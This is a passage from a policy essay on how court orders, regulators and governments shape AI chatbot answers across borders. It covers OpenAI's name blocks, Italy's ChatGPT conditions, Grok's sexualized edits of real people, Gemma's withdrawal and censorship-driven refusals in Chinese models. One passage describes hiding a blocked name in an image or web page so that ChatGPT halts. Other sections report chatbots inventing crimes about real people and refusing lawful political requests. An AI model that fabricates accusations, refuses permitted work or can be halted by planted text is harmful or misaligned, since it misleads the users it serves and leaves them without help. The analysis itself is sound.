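TR's situation is the best argument for worldwide orders. The image harms her wherever it is viewed, and a single copy abroad can return to Canada through a VPN or a friend's message. Deleting it would burden X very little, and it is hard to name anyone in another country who would lose something valuable. *Global content orders (2024)*, a Bond University paper about the Australian dispute, similarly argues that the stabbing video has no free-speech value and concludes that X should have removed it voluntarily.

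The argument is weaker for the mayor. His reputation matters mostly among people who know him or deal with him, and a few hundred residents of country A reading the story through a VPN would hardly change his standing. If he has investors or relatives in country B, he can sue there under that country's law. Such a suit may be expensive, but that is a reason to make it cheaper, not to apply country A's rule about proof in country B.

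Opponents reply that any state could claim the same power. If British Columbia can order an image removed for users in Thailand, Thailand could order a joke about its king removed for users in British Columbia. Kennett noted the widespread fear that governments would use the power for purposes "not all of which would be benign". SFLC.in's *An Analysis of Swami Ramdev v. Facebook*, a commentary from an Indian digital rights group, warned after the Delhi order that the internet could become a stronghold of "regressive regimes".

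A company that obeys a Canadian tribunal's worldwide order will find it harder to refuse similar demands from Thailand, even if, as a supporter could answer, Thailand will make those demands regardless of what the tribunal does. In 2007, Google could refuse Turkey's demand to remove the Atatürk videos worldwide partly because it could say that it blocked such material only where the law required. A company that obeys worldwide orders from some countries has to explain to the others why their courts deserve less respect, which is much harder if it has offices there.

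Judges could try to limit worldwide orders to material that is unlawful nearly everywhere. The majority in *Equustek* came close to such a rule when it doubted that the order offended anyone's idea of free expression. But the evidence about American law in TR's case suggests that countries agree less than one would expect, even on intimate images. The rule also would not justify a worldwide order against the old report of the mayor's conviction, which is lawful in country B because the two countries disagree about who must prove the truth.

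Judges have increasingly accepted the objection that if one state can order disputed speech removed worldwide, every state could claim the same power, and the objection has no good answer so far. The Australian decision of 2024 and the Canadian decision of 2026 both rejected worldwide removal, even of material that few people would defend. Courts could still order it, because both decisions depended on what was reasonable under a particular law, and *Equustek* remains binding in Canada.

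### What an order against a model would require

All these orders concerned something that already existed, such as 65 posts, one image or a distributor's websites. The Australian law requires a removal notice to identify the material, as far as practicable, well enough for the company to comply. A chatbot's answer does not exist until somebody asks a question, and the next answer may be worded differently, so an order against a model has to describe text that has not been written yet.

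Indian judges have been reluctant to leave that description to companies. The 2026 order in Ramdev's favor bans the unauthorized use of his name, voice and likeness for gain, including in AI-generated content, but its takedown instructions list individual web addresses. In July 2026, in a cricketer's suit, the same court said platforms cannot be expected to decide for themselves what counts as "similar" content, according to ANI's *Delhi HC Orders Takedown in Yuvraj Singh Rights Case* (2026). Anyone who finds new content has to go back to the court. This spares platforms from guessing, but it would be useless to the mayor, who would need a new order each time the chatbot rephrased the accusation.

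In the Austrian case, the EU court went further and held that a national court can order a host to remove "equivalent" statements as well as identical ones, provided the message is essentially the same and the wording is close enough that the host does not have to make its own assessment. The host can then rely on automated tools, as EUbusiness explains. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Facebook and digital rights activists called equivalent content "a vague concept", while others welcomed the limits on what hosts must look for.

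Suppose a court bans the statement that the mayor went to prison for bribery, along with anything equivalent, and the company installs a filter that looks for his name near words about crime.

| Chatbot's answer | Is it equivalent? | Does the filter block it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The mayor served time for taking bribes." | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes," when asked whether he went to prison for bribery | Yes | No, unless it also reads the question |
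| The same accusation in Portuguese | Yes | Only if the company has translated the word list |
| "The mayor has never been to prison for bribery." | No | Yes, by mistake |
| "An old article reports a conviction, which the mayor denies." | Debatable | Yes |

The second answer is a realistic problem, since the Google summary in the Munich case opened with "Ja" ("Yes"). Another language model that reads both the question and the answer would handle the first four rows much better than a word list. The last row requires a legal judgment about whether reporting a disputed accusation amounts to making it. Under the EU court's test, that answer should probably fall outside the order because someone has to assess it, but a company facing a fine for each mistake has good reason to block it anyway.

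An order's effect on other countries may depend more on how strictly it is worded than on the territory it names. If the company must take all reasonable steps, as under the Australian law, a filter for users in country A will probably be enough. If the accusation must never appear again, the company may decide that a filter would miss too much and retrain the model instead, which changes the weights for everyone. So an order confined to country A could alter more answers in country B than a worldwide order that required only reasonable efforts.

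*Equustek* also suggests that courts will broaden an order when a narrow one fails. The Canadian judges extended theirs from individual pages to whole websites, and from google.ca to the whole world, because the distributor kept reappearing. If a model kept repeating the accusation in new wording, a judge could likewise extend an order from one sentence to every statement about the mayor and crime. The Delhi rule about uploads would be harder to apply to chatbots, because nobody uploads their answers. If judges went by server location instead, Indian law might cover answers sent from a data center in India to users in neighboring countries.

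A court can also affect users everywhere by regulating the data a company holds about local people. In February 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld a privacy order against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, according to BLG's *BC privacy commissioner’s findings that facial recognition software company, Clearview AI* (2026). The order required Clearview to use its best efforts to delete the facial data it had collected from people in the province without their consent. It covers only British Columbians, but deleting a face from a shared database removes it for clients in every country. Similarly, if a court ordered an AI company to remove what its model had learned about the mayor, and the company could do so, the model would change for users worldwide even if the order didn't mention other countries.

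### How a court could check

It takes one click to check whether a post has been deleted. TR monitored X herself and reported new copies of her image, which X then blocked. The mayor can question a chatbot, but an answer that leaves out the accusation is weak evidence that the chatbot has stopped making it, because the next user may still get it.

Suppose 20,000 people a year ask about the mayor, and a tester asks the chatbot 300 typical questions and the accusation never appears. A common statistical rule estimates the highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of clean tests. Here that is 1%, so up to 200 people a year might still read that he went to prison. To be equally confident that the average is below one person a year, the tester would need about 60,000 clean answers, three times as many as the public receives in a year.

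Even this assumes that the test questions resemble real ones. For a worldwide order, the tester would also have to vary the language and the user's apparent location, and repeat the tests whenever the company updated the model. The company could instead search its records of real conversations. That would be more accurate, but it would mean examining what users had asked in private. A court could appoint independent experts to run the tests or search the records, much as the Paris judge did in 2000.

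The court would also have to decide which failures count. If the mayor's lawyer gets the accusation only by telling the chatbot to repeat it, the lawyer has written the statement. If a leading question such as "Why did the mayor go to prison?" is enough, ordinary users will probably ask it too. An order could set a fixed list of test questions and a maximum error rate. Judges used to banning a statement outright may not like an order that permits it once in every thousand answers, but no company can honestly promise no errors unless its chatbot refuses to discuss the mayor at all.

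Such a refusal would pass every test described so far, because those tests check only for the banned accusation and not for the loss of true answers. A careful judge could add test questions that the chatbot must still answer, such as questions about the mayor's budget or about a bribery trial involving someone else with his name. The mayor has no reason to ask for these questions, and the users in country B who would benefit are not in court.

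## What AI companies changed after complaints, and where the changes applied

For about a year and a half, OpenAI cut off every ChatGPT answer that contained the name of Brian Hood, a mayor who had threatened to sue, although no court had ordered it to. The block applied even in countries where he had not threatened a lawsuit. Other complaints led OpenAI to change ChatGPT in Italy, xAI to restrict the images Grok makes, and Google to withdraw a model from one of its websites. Some of these changes applied only in the country that demanded them, while others applied more widely, and the companies have explained them only briefly.

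### The whistleblower ChatGPT would not name

In 2005 Hood was chief financial officer of a company owned by Australia's central bank. He discovered and reported that the company was bribing foreign officials. ChatGPT generated false answers in which he was one of the criminals and had spent 30 months in jail.

Hood told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that OpenAI first ignored his lawyers' letter, then replied aggressively and relied on a small disclaimer on its website. Meanwhile, he took the story to the press. OpenAI eventually corrected a newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when someone asked about his past.

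Reports differ on how the dispute ended. Hood told The Courier that he gave up because a defamation case would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reports a settlement and cites Hood's lawyer as confirming that OpenAI had agreed to remove the false content. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) dates that agreement to April 2023, within the 28 days Hood had given the company. Both accounts may be true, since removing the false content also reduced the damages Hood could hope to win.

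OpenAI faced only a weak threat. Wilding (2024), who co-directs a media research center in Sydney, notes that Hood would have struggled to prove that anyone beyond the first user had read the story, or at least that enough people had read it to justify large damages. But a name filter takes so little work that even a weak threat can make it worthwhile.

The filter was separate from the model. When a blocked name came up in any context, ChatGPT displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the conversation. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that this happened even when a user asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. But Ars Technica found that the names did not trigger the filter in OpenAI's API or its testing site for developers. Another company's chatbot built on the same model could therefore still make claims about Hood, true or false.

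### Six names and few known causes

A reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed the block on Hood about a month after he threatened to sue. Few others noticed it until late November 2024, when users found that the name David Mayer triggered the same block. They soon found that the names Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza did too.

Turley, an American law professor, had complained publicly in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him. ChatGPT said the harassment happened on a student trip to Alaska that never took place, and it cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that he did not sue and that OpenAI never contacted him. His complaint probably explains the block, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

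The evidence on Scorza, an Italian data protection lawyer, is also indirect. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, he explained online in 2023 how people could use the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data about them deleted. Techdirt infers that OpenAI dealt with his own request by blocking his name.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know why it blocked the names of Faber, an American television journalist, and Zittrain, the Harvard professor who had warned in 2003 about fitting the internet to national borders. The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reports that Zittrain said he had not asked for the block. OpenAI told the newspaper that it does not comment on individual cases, but that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI said one of its tools had blocked David Mayer's name by mistake, and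 it removed that block within days.

Ars Technica concludes that the other blocks were also responses to false stories about the people named. Techdirt objects that this is speculation for most of them, which seems right. Ars Technica found no block on Mark Walters, although he was suing OpenAI in Georgia at the time. So OpenAI did not block everyone who took legal action against it, and it blocked at least one person, Turley, who took none.

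### Whether a foreign law silenced ChatGPT

American reporters ran into the block on Hood's name, so it applied in at least one country where he had not threatened to sue. Nothing in the published tests suggests that it varied by location. OpenAI could probably have limited the block to Australia, because in the month it dealt with Hood's complaint, it was showing an age check only to people with Italian network addresses.

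Correcting the false story fails the effective governance test, since OpenAI has its own reasons not to call a whistleblower a criminal. But the block also removed true answers. An American who asked ChatGPT who had exposed the bribery could not get Hood's name, though no American law required the omission. If the threat of an Australian suit caused the block, Australian law governed what ChatGPT told users in the United States on this small point.

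Turley's case makes this less certain. If OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing an American who had only complained in public, it might have done the same for Hood without a letter from his lawyers. But OpenAI may have blocked Turley's name because Hood's threat led it to expect lawsuits. The block on Hood's name probably passes the test, but nobody can be sure without knowing what OpenAI's staff discussed that April.

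Scorza's block would be a clearer example if Techdirt is right about the cause, because he is not known to have complained about any false story. European law would then have removed lawful information about a public figure from the answers Americans get. A separate complaint suggests how this could happen. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for someone whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about the person. If a company can't block a single fact, complying with a request to remove one means blocking everything about the person.

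### What a blocked name costs other people

A name filter can't tell people with the same name apart. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who gets an error when asking ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a student named David Mayer. Hundreds or thousands of people probably share that name, and any of them could have had trouble using ChatGPT for a job application or a letter.

The filter also let strangers interrupt other people's ChatGPT sessions. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name David Mayer in faint type inside a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user would not have known why. Ars Technica adds that website owners could keep ChatGPT from reading a page by including a blocked name in its text.

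The people OpenAI meant to protect may not be better off. ChatGPT stopped falsely saying that Hood had been convicted, but it also stopped crediting him with exposing a real crime. Turley asks whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten, and notes that American law has no precedent for the former. A professor whose work ChatGPT can't mention loses readers, and students who ask about internet regulation get an answer that leaves out Zittrain's work.

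The New York Times reported in early December 2024 that the names of Hood, Turley, Zittrain and Faber still stopped ChatGPT after OpenAI had removed the block on Mayer. It is unclear whether any of those blocks remain.

### Which Italian fixes left Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, achieved more than Hood did because it could keep OpenAI out of a market. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data while it investigated a possible data breach, and ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set the conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to explain on its website how it used people's data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT, and to provide several tools "at least" to people connecting from Italy. The deadline was April 30, and ChatGPT was back on April 28.

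The fixes did not all reach the same users:

- The age check appeared to people with an Italian network address, according to The Next Web (2023). They had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent.
- A form for objecting to the use of one's data in training went to users throughout the EU, according to Fortune (2023).
- Additional information about data use went to Europeans and, in some cases, to people elsewhere, as the Garante said in a statement quoted in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).
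- A setting that turned off chat history, and kept those conversations out of training, went to all users of ChatGPT, as OpenAI announced that April.

OpenAI denied that the last change came from Italy's ban, though it looks like an Italian rule that spread worldwide. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said the setting came from months of work and not from the ban, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT* (2023). She had an obvious reason to say so while other European regulators were deciding whether to follow Italy. But a company can hardly develop and release such a setting worldwide within four weeks of an order, so the work had probably begun earlier, though the ban may have hastened the release.

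Otherwise, where each change applied fits what it would cost OpenAI to extend it. Letting people in Brazil read an explanation on a website costs nothing extra. An age check puts some people off signing up, so OpenAI had a reason to limit it to Italy. The objection form reached people in Germany and Spain because the GDPR already applied to them, not because Italian law governed anyone abroad. The extra information was useful to people outside Europe but did not change ChatGPT's answers.

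To meet an Italian condition, OpenAI introduced a way for people to get information erased if they considered it inaccurate, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. If OpenAI handled some of those requests by blocking names, as Techdirt suspects in Scorza's case, a European procedure removed answers for users everywhere.

The Garante later fined OpenAI 15 million euros, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judges ruled that the case should have gone to Ireland's regulator once OpenAI had an establishment there, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had changed its product years before the ruling to get back into the Italian market. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and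 GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made these changes because a regulator forced it to, not because of a fine.

The same commentary describes two later cases in which regulators made demands about training data. Meta planned to train models on Europeans' public posts but paused for nearly a year under pressure from the Irish regulator. X agreed in 2024 to stop using EU users' public posts to train Grok, after the regulator took it to court. Both changes covered only Europeans' data, but users everywhere get the same model, so a user in Chicago may get a Grok that has learned less about how Europeans talk and what they think. That effect is probably small, and nobody has measured it.

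### The Norwegian father

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The answer got his hometown and number of sons right. Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply.

In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority under the GDPR, which also applies in Norway (noyb, 2025). The GDPR requires companies to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. It may suit Holmen better than defamation law, because a defamation claim requires that someone else read the answer, and he seems to have been the only person who did.

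ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer before noyb filed the complaint. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb attributes the change to web search, which OpenAI had added to ChatGPT in the meantime. The feature was a general improvement for users in many countries, and there is no sign that OpenAI added it because of Holmen or Norwegian law. OpenAI said at the time that it was still reviewing his case, according to The Decoder.

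The complaint could have a wider effect than anything OpenAI has done so far, because noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI "fine-tune" the model until its answers about Holmen are accurate. If OpenAI fine-tuned the model it offers worldwide, the change would reach everyone, though probably no one outside Norway would mind.

Norway's regulator may never get to decide noyb's complaint about OpenAI. noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that the small Irish office had no real say over the model. But the Irish regulator had become the lead authority by June 2025, and the case was still pending in early 2026, according to noyb's case record (noyb, 2025).

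### Grok's two rules for pictures of real people

Hood and Holmen were private individuals complaining about a company that could ignore them without much risk. Governments complained about xAI's chatbot Grok after X users discovered in late December 2025 that it would alter photos of real people to show them in bikinis or underwear. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites an analysis that found Grok produced up to 6,700 sexualized images an hour. The nonprofit AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing. About 2% of the people appeared to be minors.

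The company did not seem eager to act. AP's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) reports that it at first answered journalists' questions only with "legacy media lies". X then limited the feature to paying subscribers. India demanded a review of Grok's technology, French officials widened an existing investigation of X, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on January 10 and 11. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation the next day. California's attorney general announced another on January 14, and X published new restrictions later that day.

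After complaints about Grok, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, for all users (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). It would block the generation of new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

The worldwide rule on editing comes closer to passing the effective governance test than most of the other changes. xAI had designed a "spicy mode" and kept it running through two weeks of outrage, so its own preference does not explain the change. American law may not have required it either. A 2025 federal law criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, but lawyers usually take "intimate" to mean nude, and the status of bikini images is unsettled, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary. Americans therefore lost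 a possibly lawful way to edit a consenting friend into a swimsuit as a joke, partly because of the Indonesian and British governments.

But the result can't be attributed to any single country. California was also investigating, and three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. Removal would have hurt the company far more than losing its users in Malaysia. American pressure alone would quite possibly have been enough.

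The local rule on generating images fails the test because users in countries where such images are legal could still make them. Like X's block on TR's image in Canada, it also protects victims poorly. A man in a country that allows such images could generate a bikini picture of a woman in Kuala Lumpur and post it where her colleagues would see it.

The morning after X announced the restrictions, AP found that free users could still edit images through a button on X and on Grok's own website and app. X had said that only subscribers could do this, so the limit was not working. On a free account in California, the tool also generated pictures of people in bikinis. These pictures are weaker evidence about whether the ban itself was working, because AP does not specify that they showed real people, such pictures may be legal in California, and X may still have been introducing the restrictions.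 X's statement also covered only the Grok account and Grok inside X, not the separate app.

### A senator's letter to Google

In late October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma, the company's family of open-weight models, had invented an accusation of rape against her. She called this defamation and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it. Within days, and without any foreign complaint, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models.

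Google gave its own reason for the change, saying that it had never meant Gemma for consumers and that non-developers had been using it in AI Studio to ask factual questions. This is plausible, since small models such as Gemma make up facts more often than large ones. But people could have misused Gemma this way for months, and Google acted only after the senator's letter.

The removal applied to users everywhere, so developers in Nairobi lost a convenient way to try the model because of a complaint from Washington. American defamation law doesn't explain the removal well, because Blackburn would have had to prove actual malice and Google could have expected to win. But a letter from a senator carries other risks for a company that Congress regulates. The episode therefore doesn't show the effect of a law, but it is a mild example of how American officials can influence what people abroad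 get from a model.

Google still let developers use Gemma through the API, and nobody could recall the copies that people had already downloaded. OpenAI had similarly blocked Hood's name in the app but not in the API. Both companies restricted the product that a journalist or politician was likely to try, and left the underlying model available to businesses.

### Comparing the episodes

| Episode | Trigger | Change | Where it applied | Effective governance test |
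|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hood's false conviction | Threat of an Australian defamation suit; press coverage | Newer ChatGPT corrected | Apparently everywhere | Fails; OpenAI had its own reasons |
| Hood's name | The same | Any answer with the name cut off | Apparently everywhere, but only in the consumer app | Probably passes |
| Scorza's name | Perhaps a GDPR request | The same | The same | Passes if that was the cause |
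| Turley, Zittrain and Faber | Turley's public complaint; otherwise unknown | The same | The same | No foreign law known |
| Italy's age check | Regulator's order | Pop-up before use | Italy | Fails |
| Italy's information duties | Regulator's order | More detail on data use | Europe, and partly elsewhere | Fails; answers did not change |
| Holmen's false conviction | None known; ChatGPT gained web search | Story no longer appeared | Probably wherever ChatGPT searched the web | Fails |
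| Grok's editing of photos | Several governments, including California's | Revealing edits blocked | Everywhere, according to X | Partly passes; no single country decided |
| Grok's new images | The same | Revealing images blocked | Where illegal | Fails |
| Gemma in AI Studio | Letter from a US senator | Model withdrawn from the site | Everywhere | Fails; political pressure, not law |

The cost example suggested that companies will apply corrections worldwide when nobody notices them, but keep conspicuous bans local. The name blocks fit this prediction well. Few people outside Australia ask about Hood, and the block on his name lasted a year and a half before it attracted much attention. OpenAI removed the block on David Mayer, a much more common name, within days of it becoming news. OpenAI says that block was a mistake, but it would also have annoyed the most customers. Italy's age check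 fits too, because OpenAI would have lost new users in every country where the check appeared.

Grok's editing ban does not fit the prediction, because it was highly conspicuous and X still applied it everywhere. The prediction assumed that publicity would hurt a company for imposing a ban. Publicity instead hurt X for offering the feature, because most people who heard about it wanted it gone. Gemma's withdrawal is a similar case on a smaller scale. A conspicuous ban can therefore go worldwide when the public outside the strict country wants it too. This is less alarming than the spread of a ban on insulting a king, which few Americans would support.

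The companies made most of these changes in filters, settings and menus, which they could have varied by country. OpenAI still blocked Hood's name for Americans, while xAI geo-blocked new images. Technical limits don't explain the difference. Restricting the block by country was probably not worth the effort for an obscure mayor's name.

These episodes are also the ones that outsiders could detect. ChatGPT returned an error message when asked about a blocked name, and reporters could trace the block to an Australian mayor. If OpenAI had instead made ChatGPT more cautious about everyone accused of bribery, reporters would have had no such clue.

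## Chinese speech rules in models used abroad

Chinese developers have to satisfy their government before they release a chatbot to the public in China, whereas OpenAI, xAI and Google changed products that people were already using. Several Chinese developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Any restriction trained into those weights can reach people in Kuala Lumpur or Chicago without a lawsuit, a worldwide order or a threat to a company's sales.

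### What a Chinese chatbot must refuse and what it must answer

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. Providers must adhere to "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the socialist system, according to a translation by the law firm Sidley, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The ban also covers harming the nation's image, Pan and Xu write in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Before release, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to a study by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026).

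As written, the measures exempt services that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would allow a Chinese company to run a franker chatbot for foreigners.

A technical standard turns the values into test scores. The version in force in 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It describes three sets of test questions that a company should write and update every month:

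- At least 2,000 questions cover 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to infringing copyright. In a sample of 1,000 or more, at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31.
- At least 500 questions are ones the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more.
- At least 500 questions are ones it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of the same size.

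A model that declined to discuss China would therefore fail. To pass, a model has to discuss the political system without harming the national image, which is one of the 31 risks. This comes close to requiring it to present the government's account of events.

The standard also gives companies a reason to build the restrictions into the model's weights. It tests the text the model itself produces, before any other processing, so a company can't pass by adding an output filter. The test questions must cover every language the service supports, so a chatbot that offers English has to pass in English too.

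Defamation is on the list of risks twice, once for harm to reputation and once for harm to honor. A company needs to write only 20 questions about each, and the 40 together make up 2% of the smallest permitted set. A model could get all of them wrong and still reach 90%. The questions that a model must refuse don't have to cover defamation, so the rules protect the state's image more strictly than an individual's reputation.

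It is unclear how strictly officials apply these rules. The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory, although CEIAS says that companies have to meet the standard's thresholds to get approval. According to a note in the English translation, the stricter parts are unlikely to be enforceable in such a competitive industry. Companies also appear to write their own harmless test questions, so a model can pass while refusing many other questions that are just as harmless.

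### Restrictions in the service and in the weights

Some restrictions apply only on the developer's servers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics through the company's API in early 2025. For some of them, the API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. People who run the downloaded model on their own computers don't encounter this block, which resembles the filter that stopped ChatGPT mid-response when it reached Brian Hood's name.

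Other restrictions are part of the downloaded model itself. *R1dacted* still found censorship when R1 was run from its weights, according to CEIAS. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found the same in other DeepSeek models. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

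The downloadable version of a model can be stricter than the hosted one. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a China Media Project report funded by a Swedish government agency, compared two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. The downloadable version, without internet access, repeated official Chinese positions on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. Moonshot's international website, where the model can search the web, gave balanced answers on both topics and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. But when asked about Xinjiang, the website began an answer based on foreign sources, then stopped and showed a refusal.

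On Moonshot's website, web search seems to have made the answers follow the government's line less closely, while a filter blocked some of them. A foreign developer who downloads the weights avoids the filter but also loses the search results, and may get answers that are closer to the government's line than those on the website.

### How often the models refuse or change the subject

Three studies from 2026 best show the effect on users. Pan and Xu asked models about Chinese politics and repeated most questions 100 times. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked for help with lawful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government between requests. CEIAS asked the same questions about countries on every inhabited continent.

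| | Pan and Xu | Liu and colleagues | CEIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot, DeepSeek | DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max | DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 |
| Questions | 145 | 216 political requests | 40 for each of 37 countries and territories |
| Languages | Chinese and English | English, then Chinese | English and Mandarin |
| Result for Chinese models | Refused 10% to 60% in Chinese | In English, refused 86% about China and 24% about a foreign democracy | On the ten most affected topics, material about China displaced much of the answer in 24% of English and 59% of Mandarin cases |
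| Result for American models | Refused 0% to 3% in Chinese | In English, refused 23% about China and none about a foreign democracy | Not tested |

The comparison by Liu and colleagues is the most convincing because it tests how each model answers the same request when only the place changes. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities, it declined and directed the user to official channels. A model that avoided politics in general would have refused both. The models refused 28% of requests that named invented places, close to the rate for a foreign democracy, so they were reacting to China in particular.

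The 24% refusal rate for foreign democracies affects more people outside China than refusals to help with a petition in Beijing. Most of them will never organize one, though exiles and journalists may want help with something similar. Someone in Atlanta who asks a Chinese model for help criticizing the local government or organizing neighbors may get a refusal, which none of the American models gave. That refusal may come from general caution and have little to do with Chinese law.

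The CEIAS study also found effects on questions that had nothing to do with China. Kimi K2.5's answer to a question about how Australia views the international order began with Australia, then praised the leadership of the Communist Party of China and its plans for "a shared future for mankind". Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's cuisine began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. But the author asked each question only once in each language, used another AI model to score the answers, and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that may pass requests to hosts with their own instructions. The results describe what a developer using OpenRouter might have seen that April, and may not hold for the model weights run on their own.

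Users who get a refusal know to look elsewhere, but they may not notice a false answer. Pan and Xu found that about 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A reader who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt this. Such mistakes can also be ordinary hallucinations, so the difference in error rates is better evidence of censorship than any single example.

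### Data, language and caution as other explanations

The studies show that Chinese models behave differently, but causes other than the law could explain this. Developers in China train on more Chinese text, and decades of censorship have removed some subjects from that text and filled it with official phrases. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by comparing languages and found that every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, as expected if training data matters. But the difference in refusal rates between a model's two languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

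Language mattered more in the CEIAS study, which measured official rhetoric instead of refusals. On the ten most affected topics, the share of diverted answers rose from 35% in English to 75% in Mandarin for DeepSeek and from 8% to 62% for GLM-5, but stayed at about 14% for Qwen. CAISI found a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Chinese speaker in Toronto may therefore get answers much closer to those given in China than a Spanish speaker in Madrid does.

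Some differences in refusal rates between languages don't match what Chinese law would predict. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about political figures most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some of these refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the politician.

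Ordinary safety training could also explain part of the results. The American models tested by Liu and colleagues refused 23% of requests about China too, perhaps because they were trained to treat protest there as dangerous for the user. The Chinese models' refusal rate was 62 percentage points higher for China than for a foreign democracy, so general caution like that of the American models would account for little more than a third of the gap. Liu and colleagues also tested 58 pairs of harmful political and nonpolitical requests and found no reliable broader difference. The Chinese models seemed more restrictive on politics, but the result disappeared when the two most permissive American models were left out.

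Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organize people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even when the organizing was in support of the government, they refused 54% of requests. Earlier research found that Chinese social media censors also cared more about collective action than about criticism. When asked only to classify the requests, three of the four Chinese models reliably classified criticism as involving no organizing, so their refusals to help with criticism don't come from a failure to distinguish the two.

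The history of the rules gives some further evidence. A version of ChatGLM from before the 2023 measures took effect refused only 10% of Pan and Xu's questions, the lowest rate among the Chinese models, though they warn that its academic origins may explain this. They also quote the regulator's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, in which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive content. That account is direct evidence that officials got companies to change their products, but it doesn't show how much of the refusal rate they caused. Most likely, the law caused a large part of the difference on questions about China, and censored training text added to it when the questions were in Chinese.

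Censored text can affect American models too. According to Fortune (2026), a study of China's media published in *Nature* identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested and warned about the harm to Chinese speakers abroad. If China's control of its media makes ChatGPT's answers in Chinese more favorable to Beijing, the effective governance test is met without anyone at OpenAI complying with Chinese law, and switching to an American model would not help Chinese speakers abroad. The effect is probably a slant in the answers, since the American models hardly ever refused Pan and Xu's questions. Its size is uncertain.

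### Taking the restrictions out

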